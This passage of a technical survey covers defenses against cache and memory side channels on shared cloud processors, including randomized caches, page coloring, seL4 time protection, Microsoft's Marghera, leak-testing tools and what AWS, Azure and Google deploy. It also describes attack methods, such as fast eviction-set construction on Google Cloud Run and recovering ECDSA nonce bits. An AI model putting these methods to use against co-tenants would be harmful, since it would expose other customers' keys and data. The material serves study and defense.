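Most randomized caches combine several changes, and their designers usually test only the complete design. Bhatla and colleagues simulated the changes separately and in combination. They gave the attacker perfect eviction sets of various sizes and measured how often these evicted the target.

Separate mappings for groups of ways improved security in every design. Spare tags helped only when combined with all three of separate mappings, a preference for the emptier set, and eviction from the whole cache, as in MIRAGE. Storing tags and data separately is one way to provide spare tags, but it had no effect on security in itself, and keeping part of an ordinary cache empty would work equally well.

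They also found a simpler alternative, which is to use many more ways. The table shows what an attacker needs to evict the target 30% of the time from a 2 MB cache:

| Design | Lines in the eviction set | LLC evictions needed to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 16 ways, 16 mappings | 87 | 2.6 million |
| 64 ways, 2 mappings | 116 | 3.7 million |
| 128 ways, 2 mappings | 241 | 7.8 million |

The 128-way cache still needs key changes, but it can go about six times as long between them as the 16-way design. However, the hardware must search more ways on every access, which takes more power and time.

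Evicting the least recently used line protects better against conflict attacks than evicting a random one, because the attacker has to fill the whole set to evict the target. With random eviction, even a few lines have some chance of evicting it. But random eviction protects better against occupancy attacks because it adds noise to the attacker's measurements.

To test occupancy attacks, Bhatla and colleagues let the attacker fill the whole cache and counted how many encryptions the attacker needed to distinguish two keys. MIRAGE, CEASER-S and the caches with many ways resisted the attack about equally well, and somewhat better than an ordinary cache. This contradicts the idea that MIRAGE is always worse than an ordinary cache. They repeated the finding that MIRAGE does badly when the attacker fills only half the cache, but Cao and Saileshwar dispute that result too.

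SassCache did much better, requiring about 16 to 36 times as many attacker operations as a cache that places and evicts lines completely at random. With a fixed division of the ways between tenants, the attacker could not distinguish the keys even after 100,000 encryptions with each.

### What only a partition can hide

Randomizing a cache makes a victim's cache use harder to measure, but an attacker who can repeat the measurement can average out the noise. Strict partitioning avoids this problem because the victim's cache use doesn't affect the attacker's cache measurements.

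SassCache reduces the occupancy leak only as far as it separates the tenants. An attacker who controls several tenants can combine their selections. If each covers a share *C* of the cache, *n* of them together cover:

combined share = 1 − (1 − *C*)^*n*

With the 39% setting that Bhatla and colleagues tested, one tenant covers 39% of the cache, two cover 63% and five cover 92%. A cloud provider would have to guess how many virtual machines an attacker might run on the same server. Smaller selections would help but would leave each tenant with less cache. Even at the recommended 63%, SassCache caused 13.9% more misses than an ordinary cache in simulations by Chakraborty and colleagues.

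### From simulation to hardware

Until recently, nearly all performance figures for randomized caches came from simulations. Wang and colleagues built four of the designs into a processor with a 2 MB LLC and ran it on a programmable chip, which let them run Linux and complete benchmark programs. The first versions ran at up to 35% lower clock speeds than the same processor with an ordinary cache. MIRAGE lost the most because the hardware had to compare and update more tags in a single clock cycle. After the researchers redesigned the slowest parts of three of the designs, these costs remained:

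| Design | Slowdown on SPEC 2017 | Slowdown on graph algorithms | Increase in estimated chip area |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScatterCache | 3.9% | 7.1% | 1.1% |
| SassCache | 6.8% | 14.3% | 1.1% |
| CEASER-S | 9.0% | 11.5% | 2.1% |
| MIRAGE | 13.4% | 15.5% | 14.1% |

MIRAGE's slowdown is much larger than the 2% its designers estimated, partly because of the lower clock speed, which earlier simulations did not consider. The cipher also adds two to four cycles to every LLC access, and in all the designs except SassCache this delay mattered more than additional misses. The area figures would probably be lower for a commercial chip. The LLC takes up 95% of the area in this small processor, so any increase in the cache's size has an unusually large effect on the total.

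None of these studies mentions a commercial processor with a randomized cache of this kind. Purnal and colleagues wrote that chip makers were investigating the idea, but in November 2026 Wang and colleagues still described practical deployment as "largely unexplored". They also note that commercial processors have larger and more complex caches than their prototype, so a chip maker would have to solve further engineering problems before selling such a design.

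## Can every shared part of a processor be partitioned at once?

Partitioning the LLC protects one component, but tenants share many others, and attackers can target any that remain unpartitioned. When CAT blocked attacks on the LLC's data, some researchers attacked the directory and others the TLB. In *Holistic Defenses Against Microarchitectural Attacks*, Kasikci and Loughlin criticize defenses that each target a specific side channel and argue that designers should isolate tenants throughout the processor.

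### The path to memory

A request that misses in the LLC crosses the interconnect, which links the cores to the rest of the chip, and reaches a memory controller. The controller passes it to DRAM, the chips that make up main memory. According to *General-Purpose Multicore Architectures* (2024), one or more channels connect the processor to memory modules. The chips on a module form groups called ranks, and each rank has several banks that store the data.

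Other tenants can cause delays at every stage. The interconnect and the controllers can handle a limited number of requests at a time, so a tenant that sends many requests slows down the rest. Each DRAM bank keeps one row open in a row buffer. Reading from the open row is fast, but reading from another row takes longer because the bank has to close the first row and open the second. An attacker can open a row, wait, and read from it again. If the second read is slow, someone has probably used another row in the same bank.

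The physical address determines the channel and the bank, so an operating system can color them much as it colors a cache. Pan, Gownivaripalli and Mueller, in *TintMalloc*, did this to reduce delays, because threads that share a controller or a bank slow each other down. Other components need other methods:

| Shared component | How a system can separate tenants |
|---|---|
| First-level caches, TLB, branch predictors | Clear them when a core changes tenants |
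| LLC and directory | Color them or divide them in hardware |
| DRAM banks | Color them |
| Interconnect and memory controllers | Reserve bandwidth or take turns; for controllers, also separate channels |

The interconnect is the hardest part to divide because it has no storage locations to color. Intel offers a way to limit each core's memory bandwidth, but Ge and colleagues point out that the limits are approximate, so they cannot prevent a covert channel.

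### Time protection in seL4

Ge and colleagues proposed time protection as a counterpart to memory protection. It is meant to keep one tenant from affecting another's timing. They added it to seL4, a microkernel (a very small operating system core) with machine-checked proofs that it follows its specification.

The system colors the caches that cores share. It also colors the second-level cache and clears everything else inside a core when a new tenant takes over. On a switch from tenant A to tenant B, the kernel:

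1. blocks A's interrupts, switches to B's own copy of the kernel and allows B's interrupts;
2. clears the first-level caches, the TLB and the branch predictors;
3. reads the little kernel data that all tenants still share, so that it is in the cache whatever A did;
4. waits until a fixed time has passed since the timer signal that ended A's turn, then starts B.

The wait hides how long the clearing took. In a later description by Heiser and colleagues, the system's designer sets the length of the wait, which must also allow for delays in handling the timer signal.

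Each tenant needs its own kernel because tenants can communicate through shared kernel code even if all their memory is colored. Ge and colleagues demonstrated this with a sender that made one of three system calls or did nothing. Each choice left a different pattern in the cache, and the receiver learned 0.79 bits from each 2-millisecond round, or 395 bits per second. With separate kernels, the leak fell to 0.0006 bits per round, or 0.3 bits per second, which they considered negligible.

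The tenant's kernel copy goes into memory of the tenant's own colors. The tenant's page tables go there too, because seL4 makes each program supply the memory for the kernel data it needs. Placing the page tables there also stops the page-table attack that defeated earlier coloring systems.

### What time protection closed

Ge and colleagues tested covert channels between programs that took turns on one core. They measured how much the receiver learned on average from each symbol, in thousandths of a bit (millibits). Random noise can make a closed channel appear to leak, so they calculated how large a leak could appear by chance alone. To do this, they shuffled the receiver's measurements 100 times, which broke any link with what the sender sent.

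These are the results for a desktop Haswell processor:

| Component | Without protection | With time protection | Limit explained by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 | 23.9 |
| Branch target buffer | 1,500 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |

The second-level cache still leaked clearly, although the system had partitioned it by page coloring. Ge and colleagues attributed the leak to the prefetcher, which guesses what data a program will need and loads it early. Turning off the data prefetcher reduced the leak to 6.4 millibits, still slightly above the 4.1 that chance could explain. On an Arm processor, time protection closed all the channels they tested.

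They also repeated the GnuPG attack from another core, and it worked without protection. After the system colored the LLC, the spy no longer detected any of the victim's cache activity.

A sender could also use interrupts as a channel by setting a timer to go off during the receiver's 10-millisecond turn, which split the turn in two. Once each tenant's interrupts could arrive only during its own turn, the receiver always ran for the full 10 milliseconds.

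Switching tenants took about 30 microseconds on the Haswell processor before padding, compared with 271 microseconds for clearing all the caches. With 10-millisecond turns, the padding reduced performance by about 0.7%. The loss from coloring depended on the program. Ocean, a simulation program, ran 5.5% slower in total with half the cache and 0.4% slower with three quarters.

### What the hardware left open

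Haswell had no instruction for clearing only the first-level caches. The kernel instead read a block of memory the size of the data cache and jumped through a block of code the size of the instruction cache. This works only if the new contents replace all the old ones, which depends on undocumented replacement rules. Software also had no way to reset some of the prefetcher's internal state.

Researchers later added a suitable instruction, fence.t, to an open-source processor core based on RISC-V, a freely available instruction set. The instruction resets all the core's hidden state and takes a fixed minimum time. Buckley and colleagues report that it removed all known timing channels on that processor, made the core 0.4% larger and took no longer than clearing the first-level data cache.

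This made it realistic to attempt a proof of time protection. The main obstacle was that nobody outside the chip maker knows the exact order in which a modern processor accesses memory. Buckley and colleagues therefore worked with the set of all addresses that a tenant might touch. If this set stays within the tenant's own partition, the order does not matter. They proved that a system meeting this and certain other conditions provides time protection, but had not yet connected the result to seL4's existing proofs, which run to more than a million lines.

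The proof covers one core at a time and leaves out the interconnect and memory controllers. Ge and colleagues also left these out. To prevent covert channels, they assumed that only one tenant runs at a time, even on a chip with several cores. For public clouds, where tenants run simultaneously, they aimed only to stop side channels. In 2018 they knew of no side-channel attack on the memory bus and thought one was probably infeasible.

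Other hardware designs have slowed programs more. Kasikci and Loughlin report that MI6, a 2019 processor design that clears per-core state and divides the shared caches by sets, slows SPEC 2006 by 16.4%. MI6 also doesn't separate two tenants who run on the same core at once. Most of the slowdown from clearing comes from refilling the cleared components afterwards, so Kasikci and Loughlin propose saving each tenant's state to memory and restoring it when that tenant runs again.

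### Marghera: partitioning a cloud processor

*Principled Microarchitectural Isolation on Cloud CPUs* (2024) presents Marghera, a Microsoft system for servers that run many virtual machines at once. It relies on an isolation contract, which describes how to divide a particular processor's hardware threads and memory so that tenants cannot learn about each other through shared components.

The contract lets the system divide only the parts that tenants share. The team wrote one for AMD's EPYC 7543P, whose 32 cores sit on eight chiplets, small chips in a single package. The four cores on each chiplet share a last-level cache (LLC). If two tenants have cores on the same chiplet, the system must divide that LLC between them. If each tenant has whole chiplets, dividing the LLC would only waste space, but the tenants still share main memory.

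To write the contract, the researchers first worked out which threads share each component, including caches, coherence directories and DRAM banks. They then reverse-engineered the functions that map a physical address to a location in each component, some of which were previously unknown outside AMD. Finally, they looked for page colors that separate tenants in all the shared components at once. The hypervisor uses these colors to assign memory, except where the processor already has a hardware control that can separate the tenants.

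The team built a prototype with Hyper-V and tested it with cloud benchmarks and small programs that target individual components. Microsoft's *Preventing side-channels in the cloud* reports an overhead of less than 2% when each chiplet is paired with one of its nearby memory channels. A tenant with its own channel doesn't share that channel's banks with anyone. However, the tenant's memory has to fit in the modules on that channel, and the tenant can't use bandwidth from other channels.

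The alternative is to give tenants whole chiplets but let them share channels, using colors to separate their data. This reduced performance by up to 4% with 2 MB pages, which avoid much of the slowdown that small pages caused in STEALTHMEM. Both figures are for tenants with whole chiplets, so a customer who wants only one core would have to rent four or share a chiplet.

Microsoft also says the prototype removed all the side channels the team had identified. This is good evidence that the colors work on the components in the contract, but neither the contract nor the tests would cover a shared component the researchers overlooked.

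### Finding colors with linear algebra

Coloring several components is harder than coloring one because each may use the address differently. An earlier system, *Going Vertical in Memory Management*, looked for address bits that select both the cache set and the DRAM bank. Giving tenants different values of those bits separates them in both places. But on many processors, each component combines several address bits with XOR, and the cache and DRAM may have no single bit in common.

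In the paper accompanying Marghera, Hofmann and colleagues solve this with linear algebra. A function is linear over bits if each bit of its result is the XOR of some bits of the address. Such functions can be written as matrices, so colors can be found by comparing the matrices' rows.

Suppose a small machine has eight pages, numbered with three bits, *x*₂*x*₁*x*₀. It has four groups of cache sets and four DRAM banks, each numbered with two bits:

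- cache group: *x*₁ and *x*₀
- bank: (*x*₁ XOR *x*₂) and (*x*₀ XOR *x*₂)

If the system colors pages by *x*₀, one tenant gets pages 0, 2, 4 and 6 and the other gets the rest. The tenants use different cache groups, but both use all four banks, so the DRAM leak remains.

A color works for both components if the system can calculate it from the cache group alone and also from the bank alone. For the cache, the possible color bits are *x*₀, *x*₁ and *x*₀ XOR *x*₁. For the banks, they are the two bits above and the XOR of those two. In that XOR, *x*₂ appears twice and cancels out, which again leaves *x*₀ XOR *x*₁. This is the only color bit that works for both:

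| Page | In binary | Cache group | Bank | Color (*x*₀ XOR *x*₁) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 010 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 011 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 101 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | 110 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 111 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Pages of color 0 use only cache groups 0 and 3 and banks 0 and 3. Pages of color 1 use the other groups and banks, so tenants with different colors share neither.

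In general, each component's matrix has a row space, which contains every combination of its rows. The usable color bits are those in the row spaces of all the shared components. If *k* of them are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others:

number of colors = 2^*k*

The cache and the banks would each allow four colors alone, but only two together. Adding a third component can reduce the number again. If no single coloring works for all the components, the system can still separate tenants by leaving some pages unused, which wastes memory. Hofmann and colleagues also show how chip makers could choose address functions that allow as many tenants as possible.

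The method also requires that each tenant be able to use private components evenly. Suppose each core has a private cache with two halves, selected by *x*₀. Coloring pages by *x*₀ would limit each tenant to one half. In the table, each color includes pages with both values of *x*₀, so each tenant can use the whole cache.

All the data in a large page must have the same color, so a color bit must also not depend on the address bits that vary within the page. For 2 MB pages, these are bits 0 to 20. The set number on Skylake-SP uses no bits above 20, so it cannot be used to color these pages. If a component also mixes in higher bits, some combinations may cancel the lower bits and leave a usable color.

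### Recovering undocumented functions

Chip makers generally don't publish these functions. Gerlach, Schwarz and colleagues note in *Efficient and Generic Microarchitectural Hash-Function Recovery* that researchers had reverse-engineered several linear functions but had no general, automated method for doing so. Defenders need the functions for coloring, but attackers can also use them to find addresses that compete with a victim's.

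*Knock-Knock* (2025) recovers the address-mapping functions for DRAM from timing. Alternating between two addresses in the same bank but different rows is slow because the bank has to keep switching rows, so a program can sort addresses by bank by timing its accesses.

In the toy machine, algebra can turn these groups into a function. Pages 0 and 7 share a bank, and their numbers differ in all three bits. Because the function is linear, flipping all three bits never changes the bank. Each bit of the bank number must therefore be the XOR of an even number of page bits, since flipping an odd number would change it. The only possibilities are *x*₀ XOR *x*₁, *x*₀ XOR *x*₂ and *x*₁ XOR *x*₂, and any two of them are enough to tell all four banks apart. *Knock-Knock* uses this kind of calculation, called nullspace analysis, to avoid a search that would grow exponentially.

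The method does not work for every function. The number of possible results of a linear function is always a power of two, so the function that chooses among Skylake-SP's 28 slices can't be linear. Coloring by set number still works there, but a system that must also control the slice needs different methods. Nonlinear slice functions are also common in recent Intel processors that combine fast and efficient cores. Hofmann and colleagues still describe linear functions as usual in current processors, and they used their algorithms to find colors for several recent Intel models.

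Microsoft acknowledges that reverse engineering is incomplete and that repeating it for every processor in a cloud would take too much work. It is working with chip makers on contracts that describe future processors, which the hypervisor could read directly from the hardware. The contracts would also help with components that outsiders have not discovered, if the chip maker's description is complete.

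### Testing isolation automatically

A contract still needs testing, because processors don't always behave as their makers claim. *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak* (Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues, 2025) extends the Revizor tool to look for leaks between virtual machines, between processes, and between either and the more privileged software that manages them.

The tool generates a random program for an attacker and a victim, runs it with different secret data, and checks whether the attacker's measurements change. This test resembles the two-run definition of isolation used in proofs, but it is weaker because it compares only runs in which the victim uses the same addresses and follows the same path through its code. The tool has this restriction because operating systems and hypervisors usually let some information about memory addresses leak through the cache. For example, if the victim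 stores 5 at an address in one run and 9 at the same address in the other, any difference in the attacker's measurements is an unexpected leak.

Switching between virtual machines adds a lot of noise, so a single differing measurement is weak evidence of a leak. The tool repeats each measurement 15 times and compares the results with a statistical test. If they seem to differ, it repeats the test with 40, 160 and finally 320 measurements, and reports a leak only if the difference remains.

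Oleksenko and colleagues ran almost 30 million programs on three Intel and three AMD processors over 88 machine-days, making more than 20 billion measurements. Their tool found all six known types of leak that could occur in these tests and four new ones, with two false alarms.

The most serious new leak was on an AMD Zen 4 processor. If a victim's virtual machine had recently used some data, an attacker in another virtual machine could load from the same virtual address and infer the data one bit at a time from the timing of later operations. In principle, an attacker could read any memory the victim had used. Another leak on the same processor let an ordinary program learn about the last 32 or so values the processor had written to memory, including the kernel's. AMD released fixes for both. The other two leaks revealed only minor configuration details, and AMD decided not to fix them.

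In the Zen 4 test, the two virtual machines took turns on the same core. Page coloring would probably not have stopped the leak, because the first-level cache has only one color. Marghera reserves hardware threads for each tenant, which avoids this kind of turn-taking.

The tool also showed that clearing one component may leave data in another. Some older Intel processors leak data from small internal buffers. An instruction that empties the whole cache hierarchy did not stop this leak, but two methods that Intel recommends did. The tool also found that an early Linux patch for a leak from the processor's division unit did not work. Kernel developers had nearly adopted that patch before reviewers noticed the problem.

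A clean result from the tool does not prove isolation. When Oleksenko and colleagues repeated the tests that had found leaks, the tool missed the leak 4% of the time. They did not test attacks that train another tenant's branch predictor, and the tool doesn't support memory that tenants share. Because the tool allows address leaks, it also can't check whether coloring has separated tenants in the LLC or in DRAM. Checking that would require separate tests like those for Marghera.

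## What have cloud providers deployed on their processors?

Cloud providers have deployed only the simpler defenses. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure both stop different customers from using the same core at the same time, which protects the caches inside each core. Neither describes a production system that divides the last-level cache (LLC) between customers who share it. Customers who want an LLC to themselves generally have to rent every core that uses it.

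### AWS: separate cores, sometimes a shared L3 cache

AWS rents out virtual machines, which it calls instances, through its EC2 service. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes two kinds. One kind, the fixed-performance instance, gets whole cores and a set amount of memory for as long as it runs on a server. For example, a c5.4xlarge instance has eight cores, each running two threads, and 32 GiB of memory. No other customer's work runs on those cores, and instances never share memory pages, which rules out Flush+Reload.

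Burstable instances are cheaper and suit programs that need a processor only occasionally. Two of them can share a core, but never at the same time. The hypervisor removes the previous instance's state from the core at each switch. It may also move an instance to a different core, which makes it harder for an attacker to keep sharing a core with a victim.

The third-level (L3) cache, which is the last-level cache on most servers, gets less protection. AWS says some instance sizes "can share some last level cache lines non-simultaneously". This presumably means a line never holds two customers' data at once. That is true of any cache whose tenants share no memory, and it doesn't prevent conflict attacks.

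| EC2 option | Cores | First-level and second-level caches | LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-performance instance | One customer | One customer | Depends on the instance size |
| Burstable instance | Customers take turns | Cleared between customers | Other customers may use it |
| A1 instance | One customer | Customers share the second level | Same as the second level |
| Dedicated host | One customer | One customer | One customer |

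The A1 is an exception because its processor has no third level, so the second-level cache is the LLC.

AWS customers can find out whether they share an L3 cache, because AWS shows each instance the real layout of its processor. To avoid sharing it, they can choose an instance size large enough to occupy all the cores that use the cache. On a typical server with two Intel processors, an instance half the largest size fills one processor and has its L3 cache to itself.

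The number of cores a customer would have to rent for this protection depends on the processor. On a 28-core Skylake-SP, it would be all 28. On an AMD EPYC 7543P, where each LLC serves only four cores, four would be enough if they were all on the same chiplet. A customer who needed two cores would therefore have to rent 14 times as many as needed on the Intel chip and twice as many on the AMD chip.

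Customers can also pay for Dedicated Instances or Dedicated Hosts, which keep other customers' instances off the server. This stops every attack that requires another customer on the same machine, including attacks through the interconnect or DRAM.

AWS has also moved much of its own software off the main processor. Special-purpose cards handle networking and storage, so this work leaves no customer data in the caches that instances use. This avoids the problem that Xen's management software caused in the 2024 test of CAT.

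A customer who wants to separate sensitive code from the rest of an instance can use a Nitro Enclave. The enclave takes at least one full core and a fixed amount of memory from the original instance, and the two then share no cores or memory. They may still share an L3 cache, since the enclave's cores come from the same server.

### Azure: HyperClear and a crowded cache

Azure protects the inside of each core with HyperClear, a set of changes to the Hyper-V hypervisor. Microsoft developed it in response to L1 Terminal Fault, a processor flaw disclosed in 2018 that could let one virtual machine read another's data from a core's first-level cache. Microsoft lists three measures:

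- The scheduler never lets two virtual machines run on the threads of one core at the same time.
- The hypervisor flushes the core's internal state and scrubs leftover data.
- Each virtual processor has its own address space in the hypervisor, which keeps other customers' data out of reach even when the processor guesses wrongly about what to do next.

These measures don't cover components that several cores share. Microsoft relies on cryptographic libraries to withstand attacks on those components, and its developers have hardened the libraries against revealing secrets through timing. Marghera, which would also separate customers in the LLC and DRAM, is still a research prototype. Microsoft presents it as preparation in case attacks on components such as the coherence directory start to threaten Azure customers.

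Shahrad, Elnikety and Bianchini (2021), in *Provisioning Differentiated Last-Level Cache Allocations to VMs in Public Clouds*, measured how many Azure virtual machines compete for the same LLC. They calculated a competition factor for each machine. If every machine can fill the whole cache, their definition simplifies to:

competition factor = 1 − (cores of this machine ÷ all rented cores that share the cache)

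A four-core virtual machine on a processor with 24 rented cores would have a factor of 1 − 4/24, or 0.83. A virtual machine alone on the processor would have a factor of 0.

In every cluster of servers examined, roughly 70–80% of the virtual machines had a factor above 0.8, meaning that other virtual machines had more than four-fifths of the cores that used the same cache. Some of those other machines may have belonged to the same customer, since the measure counts virtual machines rather than customers. Even so, heavy sharing of the last-level cache (LLC) was normal in Azure at the time.

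### Google: whole servers and guest updates

Google Cloud also rents whole servers, which it calls sole-tenant nodes. Zhao and colleagues report that, for ordinary rentals, cloud providers in general prevent different tenants from using the same core at the same time.

*Sharing is leaking* (Castes, 2024), listed among Google's research publications, describes a design that goes further. It protects confidential virtual machines, which are supposed to keep a customer's data secret even from the provider's hypervisor. The hypervisor still decides what runs on each core, so a malicious one could run an attack on the core that a victim has just used. The Arm prototype prevents mutually distrusting software from ever sharing a core, even by taking turns. The protected machines performed about as well as ordinary virtual machines, and some processor-intensive programs could even run faster because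 nothing else disturbs the core's caches. The design removes side channels within a core but not those through the LLC.

Keeping customers on separate cores also doesn't protect programs inside one customer's virtual machine from each other. In November 2026, Google Cloud warned customers about three side-channel flaws in AMD's Turin server processors, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). The flaws could expose one process's data to another in the same machine. Google couldn't fix the problem alone, because customers had to patch their operating systems and then stop and restart their machines.

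### The attack on Google Cloud Run

Zhao and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit the shared last-level cache (LLC) in a real public cloud, Google Cloud Run. The service runs customers' programs in containers and adds containers as demand rises. Google decides which servers to use, so customers cannot protect themselves by filling a processor with their own work.

Researchers had made a similar attack on EC2 in 2015, but it relied on large pages, an inclusive LLC and plenty of time. Cloud Run offered none of these. Its containers may stay on a server for only a few minutes, and other tenants constantly disturb the cache. The best existing methods for building eviction sets took 10 to 24 times as long on Cloud Run as on a quiet machine. Building them for all 57,344 LLC sets would have taken at least 14.6 hours.

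Part of the solution was to filter addresses using the attacker's own second-level cache. On Skylake-SP, the address bits that select a set in the second-level cache also help select the LLC set, so two addresses that share an LLC set always share a second-level set. The attacker can quickly test whether an address is in the right second-level set and discard it if it isn't. This leaves about one address in 16 and narrows the possible LLC sets for each from 896 to 56. The filtering and a faster way of searching the remaining addresses together reduced the 14.6 hours to 2.4 minutes.

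The attacker then had to find out which LLC set the victim used for its secret. The victim's program repeated similar steps at regular intervals, while most other activity in the cache was irregular. Zhao and colleagues therefore used signal processing to measure how strongly the activity in a set repeated at each frequency, and looked for a set with the expected frequency.

| Stage | Average time | Result |
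|---|---|---|
| Build eviction sets for the whole LLC | 2.4 minutes | Worked for 99.1% of sets (median) |
| Identify the victim's set | 6.1 seconds | Worked 94.1% of the time (average) |
| Complete attack, once on the victim's server | 19 seconds | 81% of the secret's bits (median) |

The complete attack took less time than preparing eviction sets for the whole cache, so it must have used fewer of them. An attacker who knows where the sensitive code or data lies within its 4 KB page needs to prepare only 896 sets, one sixty-fourth of the total. At the same speed, this would take a little over two seconds.

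The secret was a nonce, a random number that a program uses for a single digital signature. The victim signed messages with ECDSA, a common signature method. An ECDSA signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*. If *z* is a number computed from the message and *k* is the nonce, then in the modular arithmetic that ECDSA uses:

private key = (*s* × *k* − *z*) ÷ *r*

Anyone who learns the whole nonce of one signature can therefore calculate the private key and forge further signatures. Zhao and colleagues report recovering only some of the nonce bits, not the key itself. Recovering 81% of a 256-bit nonce leaves about 49 bits unknown. Known mathematical methods can combine partial nonces from several signatures, though errors in the recovered bits make this harder.

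The attack relied on a known weakness in the victim's ECDSA implementation, whose cache accesses depended on the nonce, and on the server having an Intel processor with a non-inclusive LLC. The attacker's container also had to be on the victim's server already. The same group had shown how to arrange this in earlier work, and the 19 seconds don't include that step.

The result shows that a busy cache and short-lived containers are not enough to protect a signing program that has this weakness. A well-written program avoids the weakness, so the result doesn't mean that an attacker can steal every key on Cloud Run. Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Google's service, but they believe their methods would also work on similar Intel servers at AWS and Azure.

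### Did AWS rule such attacks out?

Zhao and colleagues describe their work as a reply to cloud providers who believed that LLC attacks were not a threat in practice. They cite the security design paper for EC2, which they say explicitly dismisses Prime+Probe attacks on the LLC as impractical.

AWS's current text doesn't go that far and never mentions Prime+Probe by name. AWS says that most processor side-channel attacks so far have needed a shared core and have targeted first-level caches. It concludes that EC2 has very strong protection against "practical side-channel attacks" because instances don't share the processor and memory resources that these attacks require. AWS also explains how customers can avoid sharing an L3 cache, which suggests that it doesn't dismiss LLC attacks as impractical, although its conclusion could be read that way.

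AWS's paper dates from 2022, according to Wilson's *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (2026), and AWS may have changed the wording since Zhao and colleagues consulted it. Either way, the paper's conclusion fits attacks inside a core much better than attacks on the LLC. The attacker on Cloud Run shared neither a core nor memory with the victim, and used the LLC, which some EC2 instances still share.

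### Why the LLC remains undivided

Wieczorkiewicz and colleagues noted in 2024 that no major cloud provider had announced using CAT against side channels. AWS and Microsoft also don't mention CAT, page coloring or randomized caches as a boundary between customers in their accounts of their production security, and AWS doesn't mention them in its 2026 announcements about isolation on its newest processor. A provider could be using one of these methods without publicizing it, but customers can't rely on that protection unless the provider commits to it.

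One reason is cost, since providers earn more from a server when they can fill it with many small virtual machines. Shahrad and colleagues point out that putting fewer virtual machines on each server would reduce competition for the cache, but the provider would have to buy more servers.

Dividing the cache has a similar effect because a cache has so few ways to allocate. Azure places each new virtual machine on a server with enough free cores and memory, and guaranteed cache space would be one more requirement. Suppose a server has 24 cores and an 11-way LLC, and each two-core machine gets two ways of its own. Five machines would leave only one way free, so the provider couldn't place a sixth on the same terms, even though 14 cores would still be free.

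Shahrad and colleagues designed CacheSlicer for Azure to deal with this shortage by offering three categories of virtual machine. Programs that depend heavily on the cache get their own ways for as long as they run, standard machines get as much separation as the server can provide, and low-cost machines share whatever remains. The system uses CAT to keep speed consistent. It would leave low-cost customers exposed to each other if it were used as a security boundary. CacheSlicer was a research system, although the team built it into Azure's scheduler and tested it with production records. In 2021, they wrote that no public cloud let its customers choose a share of the LLC.

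Resizing partitions to match demand would waste less space, but a provider doesn't know what runs inside a customer's machine and customers are reluctant to say. Shahrad and colleagues warn that if the provider measures demand from outside, a customer can cause cache misses on purpose to take space from its neighbors. Resizing also creates the leak that Untangle tries to limit.

Services that run very small programs make the shortage of cache partitions worse. AWS uses Firecracker to create lightweight virtual machines for its Lambda and Fargate services. Each virtual machine can start in 125 milliseconds and needs as little as 5 MiB of extra memory, so memory overhead would not stop a provider from putting hundreds on a server. CAT could give at most 11 of them their own cache ways on Skylake-SP, and page coloring could separate only 32.

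To color memory as thoroughly as Marghera does, providers would have to reverse-engineer every processor model in their clouds. That gives them a reason to wait for the isolation contracts that Microsoft is developing with chip makers.

Another reason is doubt about whether attackers would bother. Microsoft says that Azure already protects customers against attacks that are practical today, and treats attacks on the directory as a future threat to prepare for. The Cloud Run result weakens this argument but doesn't refute it, because an attacker still has to reach the right server and find a victim with vulnerable code. Many attackers may have easier ways to steal the same data.

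Finally, providers can avoid some of the leak by changing the software that handles keys. Hardened cryptographic code performs the same steps and uses the same memory addresses whatever the secret is. A program could multiply for every bit of a key, not only for the 1s as the old GnuPG did, and discard the results it doesn't need. An attacker watching the cache would then see the same pattern for every key. AWS uses formal proofs to check that secrets have a negligible effect on timing in s2n-tls, its open-source library for encrypted connections.

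This defense for keys probably requires the fewest resources, because it works on any processor and doesn't reserve cache space. But it is easy to get wrong, and Wieczorkiewicz and colleagues note that even developers of security libraries have found it difficult. Customers can also run old or badly written libraries, as the victim on Cloud Run did, and the provider can't fix code in a customer's container.

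Most programs also contain private information other than cryptographic keys. A database may use different parts of memory depending on which patient's record a doctor opens, and rewriting it to use the same addresses for every patient would make it extremely slow. Hardened libraries don't protect this information from anyone who can watch the shared cache. Partitioning the LLC would protect the database without changes to its code.

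### What the Nitro Isolation Engine proves

AWS has since introduced the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small hypervisor component that provides isolation with a mathematical proof. It runs on servers with Graviton5, AWS's 192-core Arm processor. AWS announced it in December 2025, and it became generally available in June 2026 with the first Graviton5 instances, according to InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* (2026).

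According to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the engine controls all access to a virtual machine's memory, processor registers and devices. The rest of the hypervisor still determines which machines to create and where to run them, but it must call the engine for any operation that touches a customer's data. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) explains that the engine isolates virtual machines mainly by controlling the stage-two translation tables, which map each machine's guest-physical addresses to real ones. If the tables never map two customers' addresses to the same page of memory, neither customer can read the other's data directly.

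AWS checked the proof with Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The model and proof together total about 330,000 lines. They show that the verified code follows its specification, doesn't crash or misuse memory, and keeps each machine's private data from being read or changed without permission.

The proof doesn't yet cover the whole engine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues say they have completed it for power management, the main operations for managing virtual machines, and some of the code that handles memory faults. They plan to add the management of hardware devices and interrupts.

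The definition of confidentiality resembles the two-run test that researchers use for timing. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* illustrates it with two machines that each have a public and a private register. An observer can see only the public registers, which start out equal. If a program sets the public register to 1 depending on what the private one contains, the public registers may then differ, and the observer learns something about the private value. The proof shows that no verified operation leaks private information this way, except what the specification allows a machine to release.

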